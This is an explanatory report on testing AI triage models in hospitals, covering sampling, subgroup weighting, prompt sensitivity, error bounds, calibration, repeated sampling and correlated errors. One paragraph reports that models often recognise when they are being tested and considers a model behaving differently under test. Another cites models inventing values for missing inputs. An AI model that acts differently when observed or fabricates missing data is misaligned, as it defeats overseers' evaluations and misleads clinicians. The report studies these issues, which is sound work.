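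A random sample of ordinary size will miss most rare diseases, so the hospital also needs cases chosen because they are rare, dangerous or likely to confuse the model. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which looks for failures to fix, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often failures will occur in use. Difficult cases are useful for debugging, but mixing them into the main sample without adjustment would make the model look worse than it is.

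The hospital can adjust for this by weighting each group's error rate by its share in the operational profile. In a made-up example, the model makes 10 errors on 2,000 ordinary cases and 25 on 500 cases from a high-risk group that makes up 2% of visits. The raw error rate is 35 in 2,500, or 1.4%. The weighted rate is

$$0.98 \times 0.5\% + 0.02 \times 5\% = 0.59\%$$

This is the better estimate of overall performance, but it hides an error rate of 5% in the high-risk group. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a real case of the same problem. A system that classified faces as male or female was 90% accurate overall, but it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and only 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The paper recommends publishing results for each relevant group and, where possible, for each test case. The hospital should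 choose its groups in advance, because if it checks dozens of small groups, a few will look bad by chance.

Incomplete records should form a separate group in the test. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of failures in AI agents, cites a test in which models tended to make up plausible values for missing inputs instead of asking for them. A triage model that did this might assume a patient's blood pressure was normal when nobody had measured it.

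### Fixing the system and varying the wording

Before the main test, the hospital should finalize everything that could change the answers, including the model version, prompt, temperature and other settings, any documents or search tools the model uses, and the software that turns its reply into a rating. Staff can revise the prompt as much as they like beforehand, as long as they use a separate set of cases. If they try ten prompts on the main test and report the best result, that result will be partly due to luck.

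Even with a fixed prompt, nurses will describe patients differently. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 240 decisions in healthcare, finance, education or careers, and law. They worded each probability both as a gain, such as a 60% chance of success, and as a loss, such as a 40% chance of not succeeding. The models could recommend the action, advise against it or answer "uncertain". Their answers differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of cases.

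Only 0.63% of cases switched directly between yes and no. Most other changes were to or from "uncertain", and the most common was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. This might be harmless in a chat, but it would matter in a hospital where only uncertain cases go to a senior nurse. GPT-4o mini was the most sensitive model, at 63.3%, and Qwen3-VL-235B was the least, at 21.6%.

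Zhang and colleagues also ran three of the models several times on the same wording. The answers differed much less between these runs than between the gain and loss wordings, so random variation cannot explain most of the effect. Converting the probabilities to a standard form reduced the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%. A hospital's software could similarly put vital signs and risk scores into one format before the model receives them.

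Irrelevant details can also affect the output. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, asked four models to estimate the risk that each of 50 invented patients would need to go into hospital. They gradually added up to 50 details, such as eye colour, pet preference and a liking for chocolate, and ran every version five times with each of four prompts. As the details accumulated, GPT-4o mini's scores moved further from their starting point with all four prompts. Panda and colleagues say in summary that the effect held for all models and prompts, but in their statistical tests they found no significant trend for Gemini 2.5 Flash with most of the prompts.

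The layout of a prompt can change a study's conclusion. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) examined how positive or negative material in the prompt affects how cautiously a model makes decisions. The average effect kept the same direction across six prompt formats, but its size changed. For one Gemma model, the response to negative material reversed between some formats. Swapping the order of the answer options also changed the average effects.

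Some of this sensitivity comes from vague instructions. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) found that fuller instructions gave higher accuracy and less variation than minimal prompts. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports that emotional stories did not change models' decisions in tasks with explicit rules about what the models may consider. The case of the cancelled humanities grants is consistent with this, since the prompt asked about DEI without defining it. A triage prompt should therefore define each urgency level and state what to do when information is missing, but the hospital would still have to measure the remaining variation.

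Staff could write each of 100 cases in five wordings that nurses at the hospital use, and run each version several times. A clinician should check that every version keeps the same medical content, since a doctor could read "chest discomfort" differently from "chest pain." If the live system will run once per patient, a case that the model gets wrong in one run out of five counts as 0.2 errors. Reporting only the majority answer would hide errors that some patients would experience.

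### Comparing the model with the alternatives

A model's error rate means little until the hospital knows how often its nurses make the same error. The best comparison tests the nurses and the model on the same patients, using the same labels. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients, the nurses under-triage 60 and the model under-triages 50, including 30 whom both under-triage. The nurses alone got 30 patients wrong and the model alone got 20 wrong, so the model looks slightly better, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

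The hospital could instead use whichever of the two ratings was more urgent. Only the 30 patients whom both had under-triaged would then remain under-triaged, though more patients would be over-triaged. Burnell and colleagues describe a similar possibility in breast cancer screening, where one AI system did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. Replacing the radiologists would have introduced new mistakes, whereas using both could have caught more cancers.

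The hospital should also compare the general model with a task-specific system. The few thousand visits it labels for a test are enough to train one, provided that it keeps the training and test patients separate. Neither kind of system always performs better, as the comparison of MedJev with XGBoost showed. If they perform equally well, the hospital has a reason to prefer the task-specific system, because it can inspect the training data and control the version.

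### The pass mark and the sample size

The hospital must set a pass mark before the test and should apply it to an upper bound on the error rate instead of the rate observed in the sample. Zhao gives an invented example of a customer support system that passes only if the 95% upper bound on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5%. The test gives an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, so the system does not pass. Its true failure rate may still be below 2.5%, but the evidence is too weak to support that claim.

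The calculation is simplest when the test finds no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 error-free cases, the bound is 0.99%. In other words, a system with an error rate of 1% or more would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without an error. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes ten times as many cases, and any errors raise the number further:

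| Errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |

A small test is also likely to reject a good model. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without an error. The hospital can reduce this risk by planning a larger test that allows a few errors, but it must choose the size in advance. If it keeps adding cases until the model passes, the 95% figure no longer holds. Repeating the test causes the same problem. A model exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing one test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests.

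Results for subgroups are much less precise. A group that makes up 2% of 3,000 error-free cases contributes only 60 of them, which gives a bound of 4.9% for that group. The data are therefore compatible with an error in one of every 25 patients in the group, even though the overall bound is 0.1%. To reach a bound of 1% for the group, the hospital needs about 300 error-free cases from it. Random sampling would take about 15,000 visits to find that many, so it is usually easier to select extra cases from the group and weight the results.

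The choice of denominator matters just as much. Suppose that 1% of arriving patients need immediate lifesaving treatment. A model that rated every patient as not urgent would miss all of them but make this error in only 1% of visits. A random sample of 3,000 visits would include about 30 such patients. Even if the model recognised all 30, the upper bound on its chance of missing such a patient would be 9.5%. The hospital should therefore set a separate pass mark for these patients and collect enough past cases to test whether the model meets it.

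### What the bounds assume

These formulas treat the test cases as independent random draws from future use. Rewording each of 300 cases ten ways gives 3,000 answers but still only 300 patients, so the bound for new patients stays near 1%. Patients from the same outbreak, or whose notes the same nurse wrote, also provide less information than the same number of unrelated patients, as was the case for visits to the same clinician in Nairobi.

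The formulas also hold only if the labels are correct. If reviewers notice only 80% of the serious errors, a 1% bound on the errors they notice means a bound of about 1.25% on all serious errors. Collecting more cases makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this bias. Zhao proposes including uncertainty about the labels, the operational profile and the dependence between cases in the final bound, but describes this as a research programme that nobody has yet validated as a whole.

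Distribution shift can make a valid bound on the error rate out of date. Suppose a hospital's model errs on 4% of visits by a group that accounts for 2% of all visits, and makes no errors on the rest. Its overall error rate is 0.08%. If a nearby clinic closes and the group grows to 10% of visits, the rate rises to 0.4%, although the model has not changed. The hospital can recalculate the overall rate for a new mix of patients if it has measured each group separately. It cannot do so for a new disease or for notes in a new format, because the test contained no examples of them.

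The model may also recognise that it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests in OpenAI's own evaluation. The models that Vohra and Ravikiran audited also usually recognised the most obvious tests of fairness. These findings do not show that models triage patients differently when they recognise a test. If one did, the statistical bound would apply only to its behaviour in tests, and adding more cases of the same kind would not fix this.

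Test requests should look exactly like live ones. A hospital should send real records through the software it plans to use, at a normal rate, and leave out anything that reveals a test, such as the word "test" or a long series of dramatic emergencies.

### Running in parallel and retesting

The most realistic test before deployment is to run the model alongside normal practice. The model rates each patient on arrival, but the software hides the rating from staff. Because the requests are like those in real use, the model has little chance of distinguishing the test from deployment. The hospital also finds practical problems that testing on tidy past records would miss, such as delays, outages and vital signs that arrive after the rating.

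A department with 50,000 visits a year sees about 137 patients a day and would reach 3,000 patients in about three weeks. Collecting 300 patients from a group that makes up 2% of visits would take about three and a half months. Reviewing the records may cost more than running the model. At five minutes each, 3,000 records would take a clinician 250 hours. The hospital could save time by reviewing every case where the model and the nurse disagree, but only a random sample of those where they agree. It needs that sample because both may have made the same mistake.

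Outcomes can be misleading during a parallel run, because they depend on the care patients received. If the nurse rates a patient as urgent, the patient is treated quickly and may go home well. The model's rating of "not urgent" might then look correct, although the patient could have died if staff had followed it. Reviewers should therefore consider what treatment the patient needed as well as how the visit ended.

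A parallel run also cannot show how staff will respond to the ratings. Staff may follow a wrong rating, ignore a correct one or stop looking for signs that the model did not mention. After a successful run, the hospital could show the ratings to only some staff and compare the two groups, as Penda Health did with AI Consult.

Approval should cover only the system that passed. Zhao recommends recording the versions of the service and scoring method, the users and conditions the result covers, a review date, and the changes that would require an earlier retest. For triage, those changes would include a new model version or prompt, a new format for nurses' notes, and a marked change in the mix of patients. Suppliers sometimes change a model without changing its name, so the contract should require notice of updates and continued access to the old version while the hospital tests the new one.

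Monitoring alone would be slow to reveal a bad update. If serious errors doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% of visits, this department would go from about two a fortnight to about four, which could easily be chance, and staff might not notice every error. Rerunning the old test set before switching is much faster, and because both versions rate the same patients, it shows which ratings have changed. But the set gradually becomes less useful as staff adjust the prompt to fix the errors it reveals. The hospital should keep adding recent cases and reserve some that nobody uses to improve the system.

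## Estimating reliability from probabilities, agreement and confidence

A hospital that has tested a triage model knows roughly how often the model makes mistakes, but not which individual ratings are wrong. If the model's output indicated which ratings were likely to be wrong, the software could pass those cases to a senior nurse. Researchers have looked for signs of likely errors in the probabilities a model assigns, the confidence it states, and whether repeated runs or different models give the same answer.

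### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the rates at which things happen. Among patients to whom it gives a 60% risk of readmission, about 60% should return to hospital. If only 30 of 100 such patients return, the model's risk for that group is twice the real one. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, write the condition as

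$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = r) = r$$

Here $f(X)$ is the model's probability for a person with characteristics $X$, and $Y$ is 1 if the event happens. The condition must hold for every probability $r$ that the model gives.

To measure how far a model falls short, researchers usually sort $n$ cases into groups with similar predicted probabilities and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert \bar{y}_m - \bar{r}_m \rvert$$

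Here $n_m$ is the number of cases in group $m$, $\bar{y}_m$ is the proportion of them in which the event happened, and $\bar{r}_m$ is their average predicted probability. If 100 patients have a predicted risk of 60% and 30 of them return, and another 100 have a predicted risk of 10% and 10 of them return, the ECE is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.15$, because the predicted risk is 30 percentage points too high for half of the patients and matches the observed rate for the other half.

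Calibration alone does not make a model useful. A model that gave every patient the hospital's average readmission rate would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help anyone decide whom to follow up. MedJev had the opposite fault, ranking patients well by risk of death but greatly overestimating the average risk. This is easier to fix, because a hospital with enough known outcomes can correct the probabilities, for example by lowering 60% to 30%, but such a correction will not improve a poor ranking.

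### Simulated patient timelines

Some generative models, trained on millions of health records, can continue a patient's timeline of diagnoses, procedures, medication codes and laboratory values. A hospital can use such a model zero-shot to estimate the risk of readmission. The model generates, say, 100 possible continuations, and the software counts how many contain a readmission. If 60 do, it reports a risk of 60%.

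In Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026), Suhana Bedi, Jason Fries and Nigam Shah warn that this figure is the frequency of an event in a simulation, which may differ from its frequency among real patients. A doctor who reads the simulated frequency as a forecast could overtreat low-risk patients or miss high-risk ones.

Running more simulations makes an estimate more precise but does not correct a model that is wrong. With 100 simulated futures, an estimate of 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 about 0.5. If 30% of such patients actually return, the estimate is still off by about 30 points. A model whose simulated futures matched real ones would be calibrated, so comparing its counts with outcomes can show whether they can serve as risks.

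Bedi, Fries and Shah propose five checks:

1. Report performance separately for rare and common medical events.
2. Check calibration, so that a predicted risk of 30% means that 30% of patients have the outcome.
3. Report how often the model fails to generate a complete timeline.
4. Check whether the model relies on administrative shortcuts, such as discharge codes, instead of medical conditions.
5. Test the model on fundamentally different patient populations without retraining it.

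The third check matters because incomplete timelines can change the result. If 20 of 100 timelines break off early and 48 of the other 80 contain a readmission, the estimated risk is 60% when the software ignores the incomplete timelines and 48% when it counts them as having no readmission.

### Language models as risk scorers

Most benchmark questions have one right answer, so a good model should be nearly certain of it. Hospital readmission is less predictable. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, so a calibrated model must often give a middling probability. Cruz and colleagues therefore tested 17 language models on outcomes that nobody could predict with certainty. For each person, they gave the model ten facts from a US census survey, such as age and sex, and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They calculated the risk score from the probabilities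 the model assigned to the two answer letters.

Most of the language models ranked people better than a logistic regression trained on 1.5 million cases, but all were much less well calibrated. Their calibration errors ranged from 0.14 to 0.63, compared with 0.03 for logistic regression and 0.00 for XGBoost. The base version of Gemma 2B had the lowest calibration error of the language models but was the worst at ranking.

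Base models tended to err by giving scores near 0.5, whereas post-trained models often erred by giving scores near 0 or 1, however uncertain the outcome was. Most post-trained models did better when the prompt asked them to write a probability between 0 and 1. GPT-4o mini's calibration error fell from 0.24 to 0.05, while its ranking worsened only slightly, but Llama 3 70B's calibration error fell only from 0.27 to 0.25. At least one model was well calibrated on each of the study's five prediction tasks, but the best model varied from task to task, so a hospital could not have relied on a model's calibration on someone else's task.

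The errors also differed between groups. In the worst case, Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores that were on average 0.17 lower than those it gave Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

### Confidence in the answers of reasoning models

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) compared more than ten ways of estimating the probability that an answer is correct, for models that reason at length before answering. The comparison used 347,496 answers from six open models with 4 to 33 billion parameters, to questions in medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general reasoning. Most of the methods used small additional models that took either the written reasoning or the reasoning model's internal states as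 input.

| Method | Chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one | Calibration error | Wrong answers classed as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 | 14% |
| A classifier that reads the reasoning | 0.672 | 0.160 | 29% |
| The same classifier with information about the reasoning steps | 0.670 | 0.148 | 28% |

Even the best method separated right from wrong answers only modestly, since guessing would score 0.5 in the first column of figures. The second classifier had the lowest calibration error. Another method caught 52% of the wrong answers, but it was slightly worse at ranking and less well calibrated. On one set of medical exam questions, nearly every method was badly calibrated.

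These additional models were trained on one group of datasets and tested on another. A hospital that trained one on its own cases might get better results. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also left out repeated sampling, because generating many long answers to every question would have taken too much computation. They may have excluded a better method. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions about medical images, sampling gave better-calibrated confidence than asking the models to state it.

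### Asking the same model again

In repeated sampling for triage, software sends the same patient's details to the model several times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary. It groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "2" and "level 2", and ranks the groups by frequency. If seven of ten answers are level 2 and three are level 3, the software reports level 2 with 70% agreement. Researchers call this agreement self-consistency.

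Voting helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any other. If the model chooses between two levels for a patient and picks the right one 70% of the time, a majority of 11 answers will be right about 92% of the time. If it picks the right one only 30% of the time, the majority will be right about 8% of the time, and more samples would make the wrong rating look even more certain.

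*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often models repeatedly give the same wrong answer to difficult science and mathematics questions. It collected 50 answers per question, 265,000 in total. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement in 77% of the results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models do better on such questions, but an exploratory check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, found similar overconfidence.

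A more consistent model is not necessarily safer either. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) examines a related kind of consistency, between the answers a model generates and its evaluations of answers. Among models with similar medical knowledge, the more consistent ones were more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes. Within a single model, consistency did not predict which medical concepts were most at risk.

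Repeated sampling can also miss a gap in the patient's notes. Ten runs may all rate a patient as not urgent because nobody has recorded the blood pressure that would have changed the rating. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) therefore recommends that confidence in a medical consultation reflect both how complete the information is and how likely the diagnosis is to be right.

### Asking other models

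A hospital might instead run a second model, from a different company, and trust a rating when the two agree. This works best if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using hundreds of models' multiple-choice answers on two public leaderboards. On one, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, the figures were 42% and 13%.

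Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because accurate models will tend to agree on the right answer and appear to share an error when the key is wrong. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others. Shared training data is another plausible cause, but outsiders cannot check how much two undisclosed corpora overlap.

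Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how shared errors weaken a second opinion. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the proportions of urgent patients whom each of two models wrongly rates as not urgent, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. Both models make the mistake for a proportion

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

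If one model misses 10% of urgent patients, another misses 5%, and their errors are uncorrelated, both models miss the same 0.5% of urgent patients, and the weaker model disagrees with 90% of the better model's mistakes. If the correlation is 0.3, both miss the same 2.5% or so, and the weaker model disagrees with only about half of the better model's mistakes.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false statements. After they corrected for some models' habit of answering "yes" too often, up to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families helped little. With simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states, it reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the proportion of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, that proportion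 was slightly higher across families than within them.

The team also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An evaluator asks each model separately about two opposite statements, such as "this patient can safely wait an hour" and "this patient cannot safely wait an hour". If both models accept both statements, they must have made the same mistake. But the check won't detect a shared error if both models accept only the first statement and the patient cannot safely wait.

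Adding more models can help less than choosing a good one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user without the answer key could not have known which one was right.

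No method that chooses among the models' answers can succeed when all of them are wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 models and found that at least one was nearly always right on multiple-choice questions, but that all of them failed together more often when they had to write their own answers to the same science questions. Correlations between pairs of models greatly underestimated how often this happened. Triage has only five levels, so some model in a large group will usually choose the right one, and a hospital could easily mistake this for evidence that the group as a whole is reliable.

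### Comparing how models represent a case

Researchers at MIT developed a method that compares models before they give an answer. It uses representations, the vectors into which models convert images or text. MIT News' *How to assess a general-purpose AI model's reliability before it's deployed* describes the method as a way to choose a model without testing it on real data, which could help where privacy rules restrict access to patient records.

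Vectors from different models are hard to compare directly because each model arranges its space in its own way. In *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2023) compare each case's neighbours instead. They took 5,000 reference images and ten models that differed only in their random seed. For each model, they listed the 100 reference images whose vectors were closest to that of a new image. For every pair of models, they then divided the number of images on both lists by the number on at least one. If two lists share 50 images, for example, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33.

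A picture of a fox might lie near dogs in one model's space and near cats in another's. The two models' lists of nearby images would then overlap little, which suggests that classifiers built on these models may get the fox wrong. In tests on the kind of images the models had trained on, the overlap had a rank correlation of about 0.17 to 0.42 with how well such classifiers did. For two randomly chosen images, the method correctly identified the more reliable one roughly 59% to 71% of the time. It usually, but not always, did better than simpler measures. The tests used small image models.

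Training ten large models would be very expensive, so in the current version of their paper, Park and colleagues make small random changes to one model's parameters and compare the altered copies. This requires access to the parameters, which a hospital does not have with a closed model.

The method's mathematical guarantee is that if a case has a reliable neighbour that stays close to it in every model's space, classifiers built on those models will make similar predictions about it. Those predictions could all be wrong. The ten models had also learned from the same images, so they would share any gap in that data. If every model placed an unusual heart attack among cases of muscle strain, the overlap would be high and the method would give no warning.

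### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses labelled cases to decide how many of a model's answers to keep so that the right one is usually among them. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) combines it with repeated sampling, so the evaluator needs nothing from the model except its answers.

For triage, the hospital would ask the model to rate each labelled patient ten times and rank the ratings by frequency. The patient's score is the position of the correct rating in that ranking, so it is 1 if the most frequent rating is correct and 2 if the second most frequent is. If the correct rating never appears, the score is infinite. With $n$ labelled patients and an error allowance of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$th smallest score, where

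$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 199 patients and an allowance of 10%, $k = 200 \times 0.9 = 180$. If the correct rating came first for 150 patients, second for 35 and later or never for 14, the 180th smallest score is 2. The software would then keep the two most frequent ratings for each new patient.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the 199 others, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when all the scores are ranked. It therefore has at least a 180 in 200 chance of being no higher than the threshold, so the ratings the software keeps will include the correct one at least 90% of the time, however biased the model is.

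The guaranteed 90% is an average over patients, so any one patient's chance can be lower. If the software kept the correct rating for nobody in a group that makes up 2% of visits, but for 92% of everyone else, the overall rate would still be just above 90%. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of labelled cases, and an unlucky set can make the threshold too low. Mouzouni calculates that with 50 labelled cases and a target of 90%, there is about an 11% chance that the true rate is below 85%.

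Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because new patients are no longer interchangeable with the labelled ones. If only the mix of patients has changed, the hospital can correct for it by giving more weight to labelled cases of the types that have become more common. After a model update, the hospital has to run the new version on labelled cases and recalculate the threshold.

### Certifying a model from its answers alone

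Mouzouni tested the method with five models on five public benchmarks, but used only GPT-4.1 on all of them. The main result for each model and task is a "reliability level". This is the accuracy of the model's most frequent answer on $n$ labelled cases, except that the number of acceptable answers is divided by $n+1$ instead of $n$. It ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1 nano on MMLU to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, a set of open-ended questions. The reliability level can be too high by chance, so Mouzouni also reports lower bounds, which are 1.5 to 8.5 points below it.

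The sets of answers add information, but they worked well only where the model was already strong. With a target of 90%, GPT-4.1's sets contained an acceptable answer for 95.6% of questions in a test of school mathematics, but for only 83.8% on MMLU and 70.7% in a programming test. On many of the harder questions, none of the samples was acceptable, so no set drawn from them could include an acceptable answer. In the triage example, if the correct rating never appeared for 20 or more of the 199 patients, the threshold would be infinite.

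The method handles this by adding a flag that an acceptable answer may be missing, and its guarantee counts a flagged set as a success if an acceptable answer never appeared. By that standard, GPT-4.1's success rate on MMLU was 98%. But the flag appeared on 88.6% of the questions, including every one on which all ten answers agreed. A nurse who saw the flag for nearly nine in ten patients would soon ignore it. Mouzouni acknowledges that the guarantee provides little information about individual cases when flags are this frequent.

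The certificates also depend on their labels. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 graded its own answers without a reference answer, so the 96.8% measures how often it approved them. On the other benchmarks, where the correct answers were known, GPT-4.1 approved 38% to 94% of the wrong answers it judged, depending on the model and the task. The benchmarks are public and may have been in the models' training data. Mouzouni advises organisations to calibrate on a few hundred labelled cases of their own, and not to treat the result as sole evidence of safety in medicine, law or finance.

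### Choosing which cases a person should check

A hospital can measure how useful agreement is for its own patients by recording it during the main test. In a hypothetical example, the model rates 3,000 patients ten times each. All ten ratings agree for 2,400 patients. The model makes 24 serious errors in that group and 60 among the other 600. A senior nurse who reviewed only those 600 patients, 20% of the total, would see 60 of the 84 errors (71%). A random 20% of patients would include only about 17, so agreement would be a good way to choose whom to review.

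The remaining 24 errors would reach staff as unanimous ratings, which staff might be less likely to question. The unanimous group therefore needs its own pass mark, with an upper bound on its error rate. The hospital should also record agreement on the rare and dangerous cases it selected for the test. If the model's answers are unanimous but wrong for a particular disease, sending uncertain ratings to a nurse will not protect patients with that disease, and the software will need a separate rule that refers them whatever the model's answer.
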